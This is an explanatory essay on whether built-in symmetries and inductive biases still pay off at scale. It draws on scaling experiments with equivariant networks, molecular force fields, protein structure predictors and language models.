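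Suppose a designer restricts another learner to one simple, slightly wrong hypothesis that loses 0.01 bits more per example than the truth. If the flexible learner loses its full ten bits early on, the restricted learner has the lower total loss for the first thousand examples. After a million examples, the restricted learner has lost 10,000 bits more than the truth, and its loss per example never improves.

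With more data and compute, a matched bias reduces error by a smaller absolute amount, but the ratio of a flexible learner's error to that of a learner with the bias may not shrink. In large networks, error often falls as a power of the compute C used in training, roughly as 1/C^γ. A bias that makes each example count as several, as a finite symmetry group does, lowers the error by the same factor at every scale. A bias that raises γ lowers it by a factor that grows with scale. If the ratio falls to one, the flexible learner has learned the structure from data. Experiments since 2024 have produced all three results.

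### Colliding objects

The most careful early test, *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024), used a task with an exactly known symmetry. The data were 400,000 simulated scenes in which three to ten rigid objects fall and collide. A network receives the objects' surfaces, as triangle meshes, at two successive moments and predicts the position of every corner at the next one. Shifting, turning or reflecting the whole scene, including the direction of gravity, changes the right answer in the same way.

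They compared a standard transformer with the Geometric Algebra Transformer, which has a similar layout but is equivariant to all these changes. The standard transformer also had built-in biases. Like the equivariant network, it treated the triangles as an unordered set and moved each object as a rigid body, which improved the results a lot.

In one series of experiments, every training example was new. The researchers varied the compute from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations and, for each budget, tried several ways to divide it between a larger network and longer training. They then fitted the formula

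L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β,

where L is the test loss, N the number of parameters and D the length of training. From this they derived the lowest loss that each network could reach with a budget of C operations:

- 1.03/C^0.268 for the standard transformer
- 0.14/C^0.236 for the equivariant one

The equivariant transformer's loss was about half the standard transformer's at every budget. According to the formulas, the standard transformer needs about 12 times as much compute to match an equivariant one trained with 10¹⁸ operations. If the formulas are exact, the two loss curves would meet near 10²⁷ operations, but the difference between their exponents is within the margin of error, so the curves may never meet.

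In another series, the researchers fixed the compute at 10¹⁸ operations and varied the number of distinct triangles in the training data from two million to 200 billion. With the smallest dataset, a network trained on each example about 600,000 times. The equivariant transformer's lead widened as data became scarcer. But when the researchers augmented the data by randomly shifting, turning and reflecting each example on every pass, the standard transformer became as data-efficient as the equivariant one, provided that it made thousands of passes. When a network trained on each example only once, augmentation made no difference and the equivariant transformer still performed better. Augmentation therefore made up for scarce data but did not reduce the compute needed.

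Most extra compute should go into longer training for the standard transformer, but into a larger network for the equivariant one.

The result has two limits. Brehmer and colleagues counted theoretical operations, but two networks with the same count could differ by up to a factor of ten in training time. Their equivariant code used the hardware less efficiently, and a tenfold slowdown would cancel most of the twelvefold saving. Their largest training run also used about a millionth of the compute then used to train the largest language models.

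### Which symmetries augmentation can teach

How well augmentation can replace a built-in symmetry depends on the symmetry and the network. Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, trained a small transformer to classify three-dimensional shapes, each given as a set of points, and showed it a limited number of transformed copies of each shape. It needed few copies to learn to ignore a shift or a change of size, and somewhat more for rotations and reflections. Combinations of these were harder. In a test on shapes such as knots and rings, whose labels stay the same even when the shapes are stretched or sheared, the network needed far more copies to ignore those distortions and remained less accurate.

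This is partly because of how attention works. An attention score depends on products between pairs of points, and the simplest of these, the inner product, does not change under rotation. The points (1, 0) and (1, 1) have an inner product of 1, and so do (0, 1) and (−1, 1), the same points after a quarter-turn. If we instead double the horizontal axis, the points become (2, 0) and (2, 1), and their inner product is 4. A transformer can therefore learn weights that make it ignore rotations, but it can't ignore stretches in the same way. When researchers trained a network on rotated shapes and then rotated new shapes, its attention maps barely changed.

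A plain transformer handled larger shifts, rotations and changes of size than any it had seen in training. So it already has a bias that suits some symmetries, and a designer gains less by building those in.

### Energies and forces in molecules

Chemists want to know a molecule's energy and the force on each of its atoms. Quantum-mechanical calculations are accurate but slow, so researchers train networks to imitate them. Rotating a molecule leaves its energy the same and rotates the forces with it. Open Molecules 2025, a public collection of about 100 million quantum-mechanical calculations, made it possible to study this symmetry at scale.

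In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million of these molecules. In the table, γ is the exponent, and the last column gives its implication for compute.

| Network | Exponent | Extra compute needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| No rotation symmetry built in | 0.14 | about 130 times |
| Equivariant, using simple vectors | 0.17 | about 55 times |
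| Invariant, using distances and angles | 0.26 | about 15 times |
| Equivariant, using more detailed directional features | 0.40 | about 6 times |

Here the symmetric networks' lead grew with compute and with training time on identical hardware. Augmentation did not eliminate this lead. With 1% of the data and 100 passes, it stopped the unconstrained network from overfitting, but the exponent stayed at 0.14. Adding a penalty for breaking the symmetry did not improve the exponent either.

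However, the networks differ in more than symmetry. The invariant network did better than the simpler equivariant one, probably in part because each of its messages combines information from four atoms. In a cleaner comparison, which varied only the detail of the directional features within the last network, more detail raised the exponent. The rotation group has only three dimensions, while a molecule of n atoms has about 3n coordinates, so the saving in dimensions looks too small to explain such large differences. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh leave the explanation open.

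Their unconstrained network was also a weak baseline. They used one that passed messages between atoms because the ordinary transformers they tried were unstable at scale. Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, got a transformer to work by training it to predict energies and forces first in coarse bins and then as exact numbers. The transformer received plain coordinates, with no built-in rule about which atoms interact. With a billion parameters, it was competitive on energies and forces with the kind of network in the last row of the table, given the same compute and data.

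It also learned some physics. In its early layers, attention between two atoms fell roughly with the square of their distance, as electrostatic forces do, and most of the drop came within the 6 to 12 ångströms that designers usually choose as a cut-off by hand. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre.)

### A correct hint and a wrong restriction

*A recipe for scalable attention-based MLIPs* (Qu, Wood and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens to different kinds of bias as data grow. Its transformer enforces some properties, such as conservation of energy, but has to learn rotation symmetry. The transformer first combines information from neighbouring atoms, then lets every atom attend to every other. Two optional features supply the angles and distances between atoms, which the network could in principle work out from its other inputs. The researchers removed these parts one after another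 from a network with 85 million parameters. Energy errors are in thousandths of an electronvolt per atom, and force errors in thousandths of an electronvolt per ångström.

| Version | Energy error, 4 million examples | Force error, 4 million | Energy error, 102 million | Force error, 102 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1.16 | 6.88 | 0.67 | 5.10 |
| Without angle and distance features | 1.25 | 7.55 | 0.64 | 5.23 |
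| Neighbouring atoms only | 1.72 | 8.48 | 0.96 | 6.15 |

The angle and distance features are correct hints. They lowered the force error by 9% with the smaller dataset but by only 2.5% with the larger one, where they slightly raised the energy error. The network ran about 3.6 times as fast without them.

The network in the last row is restricted to local interactions, although distant atoms do affect each other. This restriction raised the energy error, relative to the row above, by 38% with the smaller dataset and 50% with the larger one. More data did not remove this disadvantage, as we would expect when a restriction is wrong.

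Network size mattered too. With 35 million parameters, the angle and distance features still lowered the force error by about 8% on the larger dataset. The runs on that dataset also processed about three times as many examples in total, so we can't separate the effect of more data from that of more compute.

The complete system reached state-of-the-art accuracy on Open Molecules without built-in rotation symmetry. This makes it unlikely that unconstrained networks must fall ever further behind, but it does not contradict Brehmer and colleagues, because Qu and colleagues did not compare their transformer with an otherwise similar equivariant one. Other results also point both ways:

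- Elhag, Raja and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance*, trained a transformer's internal representations to be equivariant, and it performed about as well as networks with the symmetry built in. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's penalty, which did not help, acted on the network's outputs.
- *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial, describes recent work in which augmentation was more accurate with little data and built-in symmetry improved faster as data grew. This is the reverse of the usual expectation.
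- *A Unified Framework for Vision Transformers Equivariant to Discrete Subgroups of O(2)* (2026) suggests that equivariance may matter most when data are scarce, but its networks had at most half a million parameters.

### Protein structure

AlphaFold 3 is a prominent system that dropped a built-in symmetry. Its predecessor, AlphaFold 2, predicts a protein's shape with a module that assigns each amino acid a position and an orientation and handles rotations and shifts exactly. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, replaced this module with a diffusion model, which learns to remove random noise from atom coordinates. The diffusion model has no equivariant layers, and the training procedure randomly rotates and shifts each structure instead. AlphaFold 3 was more accurate than the earlier system on single proteins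 and on complexes of several proteins, though many other parts had also changed.

The change mainly made the model simpler and able to handle more kinds of molecules. Plentiful data does not explain it, because experimentally determined structures are scarce compared with text or images. Abramson and colleagues give two reasons for the change. Removing most of the complexity from AlphaFold 2's module had reduced its accuracy only modestly, and a representation designed for amino acids is awkward for the drugs, ions and nucleic acids that AlphaFold 3 also covers.

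The simpler design introduced a new problem, because diffusion models tend to invent plausible structure in parts of a protein that have none. Having removed one bias from the architecture, the researchers greatly reduced this problem by adding a different bias through the training data. They included structures predicted by an earlier AlphaFold system, in which disordered regions appear as long loose loops, and AlphaFold 3 learned to copy those loops.

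Some newer systems have brought the symmetry back. Genesis Molecular AI's Pearl, which predicts how a drug-like molecule sits in a protein, has a diffusion module that is equivariant to rotations. Dobles, Jovic and colleagues (2025), in *Pearl*, counted a case as a success if at least one of five attempts was physically possible and placed the molecule's atoms within 2 ångströms of their true positions on average. Pearl succeeded on 85.2% of cases in the public benchmark Runs N' Poses, compared with 74.4% for AlphaFold 3. But Pearl also trained on many synthetic structures and could use known structures of related complexes as templates. Its accuracy rose with the amount of synthetic data, so the benchmark score doesn't isolate the effect of the symmetry.

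The value of the symmetry also depends on what the network must predict. *Deep Learning for Protein Complex Prediction and Design* (2026), a review, concludes that the leading structure predictors benefit little from equivariant architectures, but that such architectures may be essential for some questions about how proteins move. For example, the network in *Predicting directional flexibility in proteins* (2026) predicts, for each amino acid, an ellipsoid that shows how far it moves in each direction. An earlier network, DynaProt, used an invariant output for this. If all orientations are equally likely, the best invariant prediction is the average over them, which is a sphere and so contains no information about direction. Making the output equivariant was crucial for capturing the direction of movement.

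### Do language models have weak biases?

Large language models seem to be the best evidence that weak biases are enough when data is plentiful. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, note that these models learn from trillions of words, at least 10,000 times the estimated 10 million to 100 million that a person needs. When researchers train language models on a human amount of text, the models' command of language is less impressive. Griffiths and colleagues conclude that the models lack the biases that let people learn so quickly. The comparison leaves out what children learn by seeing, touching and taking part in conversations, so word counts may overstate the gap.

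A related argument concerns "impossible" languages, which break patterns that human languages share. For example, a rule might depend on a word's position in a sentence instead of its grammatical role. Some linguists argue that if a model learns such a language as easily as English, it has no bias towards human language, and studying it can teach us little about human language. In 2024 Julie Kallini and colleagues trained models on several impossible variants of English. Critics have taken the results to mean that only two variants were harder to learn than English, but according to *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, whose two writers worked on the study, all of them were. The writers attribute this difficulty to a bias that suits language, such as a preference for links between nearby words, though the same bias may suit many other tasks.

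The reply also disputes the test itself. In a 2003 experiment, people learned an impossible version of Italian about as accurately and quickly as the real one, so people might fail the test too. It is more useful to ask which impossible languages are hard for a model and what that shows about its bias.

Part of that bias comes from the training objective. To turn "The dog that can bark will run" into a question, English speakers move "will", the auxiliary verb of the main clause. A learner could instead move the first auxiliary, which gives "Can the dog that bark will run?" Both rules work on simple sentences. In 2018 Tom McCoy and colleagues found that recurrent networks trained to make questions learned a rule based on word order. In 2025 Kabir Ahuja and colleagues trained networks on the same data with a more realistic objective, and those networks learned the rule based on sentence structure.

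### Strong biases that come from data

Whether a language model's bias is weak or strong depends on which data we count as training data. If we count all the text it has trained on since its weights were random, it began with a weak bias and needed a huge amount of text to make up for it. If we count only the few examples in a prompt, the bias is strong because it includes the trained weights. Similarly, in Bayes' rule, the posterior after one set of data serves as the prior for the next.

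Griffiths and colleagues illustrate inductive bias with a learner that sees "1, 2 → 3" and must suggest another valid string. One learner might answer "3, 4 → 5" because it assumes the rule is about counting. Another might answer "3, 4 → 3" because it prefers strings that share characters with the example. They argue that pretraining can give networks a bias towards rules, although many researchers had thought such a bias required built-in symbols. Networks trained on many small tasks can acquire such biases even at a small scale.

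Learning a bias through pretraining is compatible with *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton wants to build in only methods that can discover structure, and pretraining is one of them. A matched bias still matters for each new task, but most of it now comes from data.

A learned bias can also fit its task badly. The statistics of the training text can interfere with systematic reasoning, and a model may answer a dangerous request unsafely if it is misspelled or capitalised. Vafa and colleagues' transformer predicted orbits almost perfectly without acquiring a bias towards Newton's law. More data of the same kind would not necessarily have helped, because predicting the orbits did not require the law.

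### The price of design

According to the tutorial on rotational equivariance, the main bottleneck is often the time people spend developing and debugging a model, even in companies with plenty of compute. Academic groups may also be short of compute. Training recipes for exactly equivariant networks are less standardized, and several groups have found these networks hard to train at scale. The same transformer code can be used for text, images and molecules, and software and chips are already tuned for it. Qu and colleagues chose standard attention operations partly for this reason.

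Suppose an equivariant network reaches a given error with a twelfth of the compute an ordinary network needs, but costs an extra $60,000 to develop (an invented figure). It saves money only if the ordinary network would cost more than about $65,000 to train. If the twelvefold saving holds at every scale, the design effort pays off most on the largest training runs, even though people usually recommend strong biases for small datasets. If the equivariant network uses the hardware so inefficiently that the saving disappears, or if its advantage fades with scale as it did for the angle and distance features, the effort does not pay off at any size.

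The falling compute prices that Sutton points to don't necessarily reduce the saving from a correct bias. If the price halves and researchers train the same network, the saving halves too. But if they train a network that needs twice as much compute, their bill stays the same, and so does the amount a correct bias could save.

Augmentation is an easy alternative to implement when examples are scarce, since a random rotation takes only a few lines of code. But it needs many passes through the data, so it suits a group with little data and spare compute better than one with plenty of data and little compute. Pearl uses both augmentation and an equivariant module.
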